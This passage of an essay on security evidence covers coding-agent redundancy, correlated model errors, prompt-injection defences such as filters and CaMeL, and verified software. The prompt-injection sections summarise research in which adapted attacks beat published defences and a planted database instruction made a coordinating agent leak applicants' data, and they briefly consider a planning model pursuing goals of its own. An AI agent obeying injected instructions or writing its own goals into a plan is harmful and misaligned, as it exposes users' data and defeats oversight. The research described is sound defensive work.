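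*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and test programs. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same geometry problem, deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is very large when the points are nearly in line, even though a much smaller circle would contain them.

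Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. About 68% of the trios never failed. The others failed about 416 times each on average, close to the worst trio's 419, so voting can have helped them little. Voting removed the mistakes that only one member made and kept those that two members shared, as the common-cause model predicts. Ethereum's developers rely on a similar idea when they encourage the network's operators to run several independently written programs, but this protects them only to the extent that the programs make different mistakes.

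### Models that agree when they are wrong

People who don't trust one language model often ask several and take the majority answer, or have one model check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some of the excess is probably because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others and would mislead people too, but shared errors make a majority vote less reliable whatever their cause.

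More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them, so the problem may grow as models improve. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A second model may therefore be a poor safeguard on the questions the first one gets wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on a benchmark of legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

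Voting worked somewhat better for programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 problems. A vote among five solutions raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the solutions failed independently. When one model wrote all the versions, the share was below 30%, so mixing models is worthwhile.

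In all these experiments, the versions did the same job and nobody was trying to make them fail. Layers of different kinds, such as an electronic record and a paper receipt, may well share fewer weaknesses. But an attacker would target any mistakes the versions shared. If he knew that several programs mishandled points in a straight line, he could send only such points.

### Adapting the test to the defence

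Attackers search for weaknesses in AI models. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to break its maker's rules. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for AI agents, which can send messages or make payments as well as write text.

Researchers had met the underlying difficulty earlier, with image-recognition programs, which can misidentify a picture that an attacker has altered slightly. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many defences scored well against a fixed set of altered pictures, then failed when researchers adapted the attack to the defence. In 2020 another group broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to test them against adapted attacks.

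Most designers of defences for language models nevertheless went back to testing against fixed collections of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two defences that arrange the text to keep the model's attention on the user's request had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. The success rate against a model trained to resist injected instructions rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, one let through 71% and the other three more than 90%.

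Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters did not solve the problem, since their attacks still got past the model and every filter. This is the most direct evidence for Coral's claim about weak layers. The filters probably share a weakness because three of the four are small models trained in much the same way, on harmless text and known attacks, so an attack unlike those examples is likely to pass all three. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a lightweight way to stop unsophisticated attackers.

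The testers gave themselves a lot of computing power and sometimes more information than an outsider would have, so 90% is not a typical criminal's success rate. Ma and colleagues used a weaker attacker, an automated system that learns only whether each attempt worked and makes six rounds of improvements. On agents running GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the filter PIGuard blocked every attack in a standard set but let through 28% of the adapted ones. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, it let through 71%. The two experiments used different settings, but together they suggest that the filter's effectiveness depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries.

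### Keeping instructions away from data

Some defences work without recognising an attack. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" (2025), is designed on the assumption that the agent will read hostile instructions, and it limits what those instructions can do. Five of its ten designers also worked on Nasr and colleagues' attacks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain how CaMeL works in "Can CaMeLs Talk?" (2026). Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague.

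1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program: fetch the notes, have them summarised, send the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes as a value that the planning model can't see.
3. A second model, which has no access to any tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
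4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before it uses a tool, it checks whether the security policies allow that tool to receive that data.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan, however persuasive the text is, because the planner chooses the actions before any model reads the notes. If the notes contain an order to email the company's accounts to a stranger, the second model may try to obey, but it can only write a bad summary. CaMeL does not guarantee that the summary is true. If the plan depends on whether the notes mention a delay, false notes can also change which of the planned actions the agent takes.

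Unlike a filter, which has to recognise every malicious instruction, CaMeL still works if it recognises none, much as Coral's hash still works if a thief gets the file. CaMeL also suits people who cannot change the model itself, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends it to companies for this reason. An open-source project that uses somebody else's model would benefit in the same way, and could write the separation into its code for anyone to check.

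CaMeL also makes agents finish fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks that a coordinating agent divides among specialist agents. With CaMeL protecting each agent, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One reason is that the planner must decide how to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

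Less strict designs can interfere less with an agent's work. Progent applies a form of least privilege by restricting an agent to the tools that the user's request seems to need. On GPT-4o-mini, it cut the success rate of Ma and colleagues' attacks from 52.4% to 7.7%, and it reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points on any model. Many users would probably accept that trade-off, but 7.7% is high for an agent that handles money, since an attacker can try again.

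### Where the redesign gave way

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it does not hold when agents work together. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database, and the first two agents correctly treated it as data. But the coordinator included that data in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

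As in Lowe's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, the recipient was wrong about where a message came from. To repair this, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps them apart. In a test with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the repair. On the 112 jobs, the repair lowered performance by another 3.2 points. Without the repair, CaMeL on each agent blocked nearly every attack in that test, but its designers could no longer guarantee that it would.

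An attacker may not need to give the agent an order if he can make it accept a wrong value, such as somebody else's account number. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against undefended agents and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies. None succeeded with the strictest tracking of where data came from. But somebody has to write the policies, and the study found that complete ones were much harder to write for real work than for a test.

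*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a starker version of the same trade-off. When its researchers reran CaMeL without the policy checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. Two attacks succeeded without the checks because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, so the planner wrote a program that in effect handed control to whoever had written the file. CaMeL's designers regard such requests as outside their threat model, which seems reasonable, since separating instructions from data can't protect a user who asks the agent to treat data as instructions. People do make such requests, though. Ma and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, and found that attacks generally succeeded more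 often on tasks like this.

These results support a weaker form of Coral's claim. The redesign held up much better than the filters against the attack it was built for, and it failed where one of its assumptions was false. But researchers could name each assumption, and for two of the failures they found a change that blocked every attack they tried. It is much less clear what to repair in the filters. The redesign doesn't make layers unnecessary, because a filter might catch some of the false data that CaMeL lets through.

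### Attackers stronger than the testers

Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove that it is robust. The repaired version of CaMeL stopped all 949 attacks on each model, but that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.4% for attacks of the same kind. Even at 0.1%, somebody who could try 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The 949 attacks also came from an existing benchmark, not from anyone trying to defeat the repair.

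Better attackers find more weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together broke every defence in a selected set of cases, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Ma and colleagues expect their own system to improve as the language model that runs it improves. A defence's score can therefore get worse without any change to the defence, and a good score from 2025 is weak evidence of how it would do against the attackers of 2027.

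CaMeL's guarantee is different in kind because it comes from an argument about the design that does not depend on how clever the hidden instructions are. A stronger attacker would have to look for a bug in the interpreter, a gap in the policies or a careless request. Engineers can reduce the risk of bugs in the interpreter by proving properties of its code, though proofs also rest on assumptions. CaMeL also assumes that the planning model is trustworthy. If that model pursued goals of its own, it could write them into the plan, and the interpreter would carry out whatever the policies allowed. None of these experiments tested a planner like that, which is the kind of opponent Yudkowsky had in mind.

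## Records of organisations that changed how software is written

Tests of a defence last days or months, but widely used software has to withstand attackers for years. Microsoft, Google and the volunteers who develop the OpenBSD operating system each changed how their programmers work so that security would depend less on one person's attention at a given moment. These organisations were not randomly assigned their methods, so comparisons between them are rougher than those in the Bonn experiments, but their records cover far more code and involve real attackers.

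### Penetrate and patch

The older habit, which engineers call *penetrate and patch*, is to attack a system, repair the holes that the attack reveals, and repeat. The US Air Force examined it in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) reported the conclusions of a panel of experts, who judged that repairs could not make existing systems trustworthy, because testers would have to find every hole and an intruder needs only one. The panel urged the Air Force to start developing systems designed for security "without delay". Each system would be built around a small mechanism that checks every request for data, that no program can alter or bypass, and that people can examine completely. This design fits what Yudkowsky called deep security in his dialogue 45 years later.

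Air Force testers then attacked Multics, probably the most secure operating system on the market. They got in through an obsolete entry point left over from a student's thesis. It handled its inputs incorrectly, and the testers used this to make the innermost part of the system alter itself. They installed a tool that could read any file, and at a meeting they handed one of the developers his own password on a slip of paper. Patching that hole would not have shown how many others remained.

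Software may contain too many security bugs for patching to make much difference. According to Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, typical commercial code has about one serious security bug per 3,000 lines, so a product with 30 million lines would have 10,000. If its makers fixed 100 a year, 9,000 would remain after ten years, and an attacker who found one of the original bugs at random would have a 90% chance that it was still unfixed. The post was about *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, in which Eric Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding holes in a program at a constant rate, however many they patch. In practice people tend to find the easy holes first, so patching is probably somewhat more useful than this example suggests.

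### Microsoft after the memo

In January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told his staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft already had a team that trained programmers and helped them review their designs and code. Its director of security assurance, Steve Lipner, had signed the Air Force panel's report thirty years earlier. He told DevX, a site for programmers, that by the end of 2001 it was clear that the next versions of Windows needed more than the team's training and reviews.

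His team halted production of Windows Server 2003 and trained nearly 10,000 developers, according to TechSpective's *The Business World Owes a Lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014). Microsoft then turned the emergency effort into a standing process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which it launched in 2004. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, described its main steps:

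1. At the start of a project, a central security team assigns the product team an adviser, known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy".
2. The product team lists everything an attacker could reach and writes a threat model for each component.
3. While writing the code, programmers follow set rules, run tools that scan for known kinds of mistake, and feed the program deliberately malformed inputs, a method called *fuzzing*.
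4. Two to six months before completion, the central team carries out a Final Security Review.

The process was compulsory for any software that connected to a network, handled personal data or was meant for organisations. Software such as "The Magic School Bus", a series of games for young children, was exempt. Lipner and Howard reported that the central team agreed threat modelling was the most valuable part, and wrote that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security". If the final tests revealed many holes, the team was supposed to fix them and also go back to the step that had let them through.

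Microsoft's own counts of security bulletins, the notices it issues with its repairs, fell sharply.

| Product | Before | After | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server, critical or important bulletins | 40 (Windows 2000) | 9 (Windows Server 2003) | First 320 days on the market |
| SQL Server 2000, a database program | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after the service pack that followed its security review |
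| All Microsoft products | 72 (in 2002) | 45 (in 2004) | Calendar year |

The first two rows come from Microsoft and the third from eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, which also gave a later count of 62 Windows bulletins before the change and 24 after it. That is a fall of 61%, compared with 78% in the table, so the size of the improvement depends a good deal on the counting method. One bulletin can cover several flaws, and Microsoft decided which flaws deserved one. A new server product also has few users in its first year, which gives attackers less reason to study it. But many more people were attacking Windows in 2003 than in 2000, so the true improvement may have been larger than the fall in bulletins. Lipner and Howard themselves called it premature to claim that the SDL had been proved to work.

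The clearest effect came from leaving features out of the default installation. Microsoft issued one security bulletin for the web server in Windows Server 2003 in its first two years, and the flaw was in a component that it no longer installed by default. Customers who had not installed that component were protected even before anyone found the flaw.

Lipner told Dark Reading, in *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up*, that he had been naive to believe security could be solved in a provable way. The SDL was less ambitious and made ordinary paranoia routine for thousands of people. Most of it consisted of finding programmers' mistakes rather than making them impossible.

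### Mistakes that do not compile

Some mistakes can be made impossible for most programmers. A *memory error* happens when a program reads or writes a place in the computer's memory that does not belong to the data it is handling. One kind is the buffer overflow. Another is *use after free*, in which a program gives back a piece of memory but keeps using the old address after other data has been stored there. An attacker who controls what gets written can often take over the program. Most operating systems are written in C and C++, which leave it to the programmer to avoid these errors.

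Rust, a newer language, stops a program that asks for the tenth item in a list of nine before it touches the memory. Each piece of memory belongs to a single variable, its owner, and is released when the owner goes away. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the machine, rejects any program that might use an address after that point, or in which one part could change a piece of data while another part is still using it. A programmer who makes one of these mistakes gets an error message instead of a finished program. Java offers similar protection by cleaning up memory while the program runs, but this takes time and gives the programmer less control, which makes it a poor fit for the lowest layers of an operating system.

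Google began using Rust in Android, its phone operating system, and published figures on the results. *How Rust is Making Android Safer* (21CTO) gives the figures for 2019 and 2022, and The Hacker News (2025) reported the later count. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), an article by a Google engineer, gives the latest annual figure.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
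|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | Fewer than 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | No count in the article | Below 20% |

The drop in memory errors' share of vulnerabilities exaggerates the overall gain. If the 223 memory errors in 2019 were 76% of the total, Android had about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds that year, such as missing permission checks. The same calculation gives about 160 for 2022, so these other flaws more than doubled while memory errors fell by 62%. Perhaps researchers looked harder for other flaws once memory errors became scarce, or perhaps a growing system had more of them. The total still fell, from about 290 to about 240, and memory errors tend to be among the most dangerous flaws.

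Google achieved this by writing more of its new code in Rust while leaving most of Android's old code alone. By 2025 its engineers were adding slightly more Rust than C++. This works because people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code. If Android's C and C++ lost a quarter of its remaining memory errors each year and gained no new ones, the yearly count would fall from 223 to about 53 in five years, which is close to what happened. Some of the decline may therefore be due to old code improving with age rather than to Rust. But the count falls only if programmers add new errors more slowly than they remove old ones, and Rust let them do that.

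Vander Stoep reported about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++ over Android's history. In about five million lines of Rust, Google had found one potential vulnerability, which it fixed before release. If the true rate in Rust were one per million lines, Google should have found about five, and the chance of finding one or none would have been only 4%. The Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to search it, which could explain part of a thousandfold difference but hardly most of it.

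The single case was a buffer overflow in a program for reading image files. It was possible because Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks inside blocks marked "unsafe". These blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, and an operating system needs them to talk to hardware. Android's memory allocator, the component that hands out memory, had placed forbidden zones around the data, so the overflow would have caused a crash instead of a break-in. Coral would approve of having one main defence and a simple fallback. She would approve less of Android's old C++ code, where Google repaired a buffer overflow in November 2026, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026). The flaw was in code for making picture and video previews, in a file dated 2017. An attacker might have used it to take over a phone without the owner touching anything,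 and 43.6% of active devices run versions too old to receive the repair.

### Safe coding

Google applies the same idea beyond memory. In *Safe Coding*, a Google technical report, Christoph Kern (2025) traces many persistent vulnerabilities to common programming tools that are safe only under certain conditions, which programmers break without noticing. Whether a condition holds may depend on code that somebody else wrote, thousands of lines away. Kern argues that educating developers and hunting for bugs have not reduced these flaws to an acceptable level.

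For example, a website might build a database command by joining the text "find the customer named" to whatever the visitor types. If the visitor types a name, a punctuation mark that ends the name, and then a second command, the database may carry out both commands. Programmers know they should neutralise such marks, but if a large site builds commands in 10,000 places and its programmers get this right 99.9% of the time, ten places are still vulnerable.

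In *safe coding*, the function that sends commands to the database accepts only a special type of value, not ordinary text. Only a small piece of code can make such a value, and it keeps the commands the programmer wrote separate from the visitor's words. If a programmer joins the two by hand, the result has the wrong type and the program will not compile. Specialists check the small piece of code carefully, and the compiler checks the other 10,000 places whenever somebody changes them. Maxwell's company needed this repair for its web pages. The method also resembles CaMeL's separation of instructions from data.

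Kern (2024) notes in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* that the principles are old, citing Saltzer and Schroeder. Programmers could have read them at any time in the past fifty years. Safe coding differs by building them into a tool that programmers can't forget to use.

### OpenBSD's long audit

OpenBSD's developers still use C, but they have audited their code continuously since 1996, and when they find a new kind of mistake they search the whole system for it. A fresh installation runs very few services, which keeps the attack surface small, and the developers fix bugs without first establishing that an attacker could exploit them. They do not treat every crash as a security hole, however. Their published list of fixes separates security from reliability and often puts crashes under reliability. OpenBSD has long advertised only two remote holes in its default installation in its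 whole history, which is impressive but does not cover anything a user switches on later.

Outside researchers have examined OpenBSD's record in more detail, beginning with Ozment and Schechter (2006), who studied fifteen versions released over seven and a half years in *Milk or Wine*. They found that 61% of the lines in the latest version and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities dated from before the study began. They also found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws declined over time, which counts against Rescorla's suggestion of a constant rate, at least for a system that experts audit this carefully. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years and found a similar result. They added that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors, since the improvement comes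 from years of repairs, which new code will also need.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine that responded over TCP, the internet's usual protocol. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start. This was normally harmless, because a receipt for bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as one for bytes 1 to 10.

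Another mistake came later in the code. If one report closed the only gap in the list and also opened a new one, the program would try to attach the new gap to an entry it had just deleted. This required the start of the range to lie at or before the gap and also after the highest byte yet acknowledged. An attacker could meet both of these seemingly contradictory conditions because of how OpenBSD compared TCP's numbers. The numbers run to about four billion and then start again from zero, so OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting and checking the sign of the result. The sign is wrong when the numbers are about two billion apart. Nothing checked the start of the range, so an attacker could choose one that far away, and the program would find both conditions true.

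The missing check was a harmless failure in Felten's sense, and his "second way" would have been to add it without first working out what its absence could lead to. OpenBSD's habit of fixing bugs without waiting for proof that they are dangerous did not help, because honest traffic never revealed this one. Skilled readers missed it too. Check Point Research's *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD* (2019) examined the same part of the program and reported a different flaw. OpenBSD issued a repair on 25 March 2026, before Anthropic's announcement. The search that found the bug took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

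Rust would have forced the programmer to say what should happen if the entry was missing. A programmer who was sure this could never happen might have told the program to stop, and the machine would still have crashed. *A 27-Year-Old Authentication Bypass in OpenBSD's PPP Stack*, by Argus, describes a one-line error that had broken a password check since 1999. Rust would have done even less about this flaw, because an error in the logic of a check can occur in any language.

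### What the counts measure

All these records count only the flaws people found, and that number depends on how hard they looked. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed worldwide doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July as AI systems joined the search, though software had not become twice as bad in those six months. Google's monthly repairs for Android rose from 25 flaws in October 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) to 216 in November. Ozment and Schechter's densities for new OpenBSD code, at most 33 flaws per million lines, appear thirty times lower than Android's historical figure for C and C++, but Android has billions of users and so attracts many more people looking for flaws.

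Attackers also move to whatever is easiest. In 2026, 14% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of company networks. A phone maker that removes memory errors from its software protects its own customers, but some attackers will move to other targets, so the company's record overstates the benefit to everybody else.

These problems affect Rust's advantage in development speed less because Google measured it inside one organisation. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The comparison covers only first-party Android developers, many of whom write both languages. It probably leaves out much of the effort of learning Rust and building the tools around it, and engineers may have chosen Rust for the jobs that suited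 it.

### How rare the person has to be

The overlap between Google's two groups of programmers is the best evidence in these records against Coral's claim that security depends on a rare kind of person. Many of the same people wrote code in both languages and made roughly a thousand times fewer memory errors per line in one of them, a difference that a rare talent can't explain. For memory errors, an ordinary programmer with the right compiler does much better than OpenBSD's specialists did with C in the case of the deleted list entry, though the compiler would not have prevented the flaw in the password check.

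The claim may still hold for whoever designs the compiler or the small piece of code behind a safe database function. Kern's method deliberately puts the difficult reasoning there, so somebody has to be good at it. But a project needs such people only occasionally and can reuse their work, as the Bonn students did with bcrypt. We can't tell from the records how few people could have invented Rust's rules, which drew on decades of published research.

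Coral's claim that nobody can add security to a finished product is too strong. Microsoft did much of its security work on Windows Server 2003 when the product was nearly complete, and it reviewed SQL Server 2000 years after release, yet both then had fewer serious security bulletins. The improvements were only partial, though, and Lipner and Howard thought the best time to improve security was while planning a new version. Security also doesn't always cause the 50% slowdown that Coral expects in new territory, since Google's engineers seem to have become faster once they had learned Rust. Microsoft's decision to halt development of Windows Server 2003 to train thousands of people fits her estimate better.

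The records support her more on authority. Microsoft's advisers had trained and helped programmers throughout the development of Windows XP, and Lipner concluded that more was needed. The changes that followed had the chairman's support, and Lipner and Howard wrote that the work would have been much harder without active backing from top management. OpenBSD is open source, but its founder, Theo de Raadt, still leads it and can refuse a change. A compiler reduces the need for such a person because it rejects unsafe code from anyone, including the founder. Somebody still has to persuade the project to adopt it and keep people from marking code "unsafe" whenever the compiler rejects it.

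## Formally verified software and what its proofs left out

Rust's compiler rules out one family of mistakes in every program it accepts. *Formal verification* goes further. Engineers specify mathematically what a program must do, prove that it does this for every possible input, and have a computer check the proof. No other practice has taken Coral's advice to write down every assumption as far. Buterin's case for decentralised defence also relies on formal verification, because people who don't trust each other can all check the same proof.

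### A payment to yourself

Suppose a small bank keeps its customers' balances in a list, and a function moves an amount n from account A to account B. Amounts are never negative.

1. Read A's balance, x, and B's balance, y.
2. If n is greater than x, stop.
3. Set A's balance to x − n.
4. Set B's balance to y + n.

A *specification* is an exact statement of what the program should do. An engineer might write that, for any two different accounts A and B, if n is at most A's balance, then A ends with n less, B ends with n more, and no other balance changes, and that if n is larger, nothing changes. The *proof* is short. If n is greater than x, the function stops before it writes anything. Otherwise, step 3 gives A the right balance, and step 4 gives B the right balance without changing A's, because B is a different account. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step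 follows by the rules of logic.

Alice, who has 100, pays 100 to herself. A and B are the same account, so x and y are both 100. Step 3 sets her balance to 0 and step 4 sets it to 200. After paying herself her whole balance ten times, she has 102,400.

The checker correctly accepted the proof, but the engineer had left out the case in which A and B are the same. This is an easy mistake to make, because the proof doesn't work without the word "different". If the engineer omits the word, the checker rejects the last step, and the engineer may then find the bug or may add the word and move on. A second requirement, that no payment changes the total of all balances, would have exposed the problem. A tester who picked both accounts at random from a list of ten would also have exposed it, since about one try in ten would be a payment from an account to itself.

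Even with a better specification, the bank would still have to trust the checker, the compiler, the hardware and any other code that can write to the list. Engineers call the parts a proof takes for granted the *trusted computing base*. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* reduces these to three assumptions: the specification matches the idea in somebody's head, the checker catches any errors in the proof, and the mathematical model covers whatever happens in the real world.

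### A kernel in twenty person-years

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw there can undo every other protection. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished verifying seL4, a small kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the C code always behaves as their specification describes. If their assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, get stuck in an endless loop or suffer a buffer overflow. The kernel comes close to the small, completely checkable mechanism that the US Air Force's panel had wanted in 1972.

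The team first proved that a detailed design matched the specification, and then that the C code matched the design. Before the second stage began, students using the kernel and an effort to move it to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The second proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the design or changes made in one place and not in another, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

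The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine for general tools, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Changes also took a lot of work. A new way of replying to messages affected less than 5% of the code, but the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof because the feature broke rules that many other parts relied on. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards collected figures for other projects in a 2017 article on a US military programme.

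| Verified program | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 |
| CertiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
| RockSalt, which confines untrusted code in a browser | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | Under 2 |

Klein and colleagues admitted that a cynic might say the proof only shows that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the specification is a third as long as the code in the same notation, uses simpler ideas, and excludes whole classes of error.

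The team also publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs depend on about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of kernel startup code being correct, and on the hardware working as modeled. Devices that write directly to memory, as many network cards do, must not overwrite the kernel, so anyone who uses such a device has to verify its driver as well. The proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing channels, like the slightly slower "Nope" that gave away the password in Yudkowsky's fortress.

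The list of assumptions can also get shorter. In 2009 the seL4 team had to assume that the compiler was correct, but for some processors an automatic tool now proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code. Users still have to check that the proof covers the kernel they are running. June Andronick, a member of the original team, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 doesn't mean having a verified kernel, because the team has not verified every configuration.

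### Six weeks with a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried these methods on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the programme hired a red team of professional attackers to try to break in before and after the engineers rebuilt the software. The attackers had no physical access to the vehicles, but they had all the source code and design documents, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle. The engineers assumed that the hardware was correct.

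In the first six weeks, the red team found serious flaws in every vehicle. They took over a small quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. The engineers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in a language that prevents memory errors. They proved that the new version discards any message that is malformed or lacks proper credentials, and acts on every valid message that reaches it. They could not prove that messages would arrive, since an enemy can jam the radio. The red team spent another six weeks on the rebuilt quadcopter and could not break in.

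The comparison of the two quadcopters is fair, but it is a weak test of the value of formal proof. The original quadcopter had no security, so checking credentials would have stopped the hijacking even without proofs.

For a harder test, the engineers added a second computer running seL4, which kept the flight communications in one compartment and an ordinary Linux system, with a camera program, in another. They gave the red team full control of the Linux compartment, and the team failed to break out of it in six weeks. During one flight the attackers destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. The engineers used the same arrangement on an unmanned Boeing helicopter big enough for two people, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

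Fisher and colleagues compare this to strengthening a building against earthquakes by rebuilding its foundations and putting the old structure back on top. They agree with Coral that nobody can simply add security to a finished system, but they made a vehicle much safer while keeping an unsafe program on board, much as Qubes isolates unsafe programs in compartments. However, they had to rebuild the foundation, and the proof covered only attacks that came through the kernel.

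### Random programs for a proved compiler

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy developed together with a proof that the machine code it produces does what the C program specifies. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers. They built a tool that writes random but valid C programs, compiled each program with several compilers, and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, sometimes silently produced wrong code.

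CompCert's errors were all in parts that the proof didn't cover. For example, one instruction had room for only a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768, and CompCert tried to put −44,432 there. Its mathematical model of the processor had no such limit. The next program in the chain caught the error. The other compilers often made mistakes in the stages that rearrange a program to make it faster. Leroy had proved those stages correct in CompCert, and about six years of processor time spent on testing found no mistakes in them. By early 2011 a newer version of CompCert was the only compiler in which the tool could find no wrong code.

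Pedro Fonseca and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2017, when they studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers have to keep shared data consistent. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong answers. Most were at the boundary between the verified part and the ordinary code around it, and they found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Protocol bugs are common in unverified systems, so the proofs were worth having, but they did not stop the systems from failing.

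### Rounding with the wrong number

A 2026 dispute over cryptographic software showed that random tests are no substitute for reading the specification. Cryspen publishes what it calls high-assurance cryptography libraries, including code that the messaging app Signal uses. Nadim Kobeissi, of the auditing firm Symbolic Software, listed thirteen vulnerabilities in two of these libraries. According to his paper *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), nine were in unverified code. One of them caused decryption failures in Signal. Another was a counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library reused numbers that were supposed to be unique, which can let an attacker forge or read messages.

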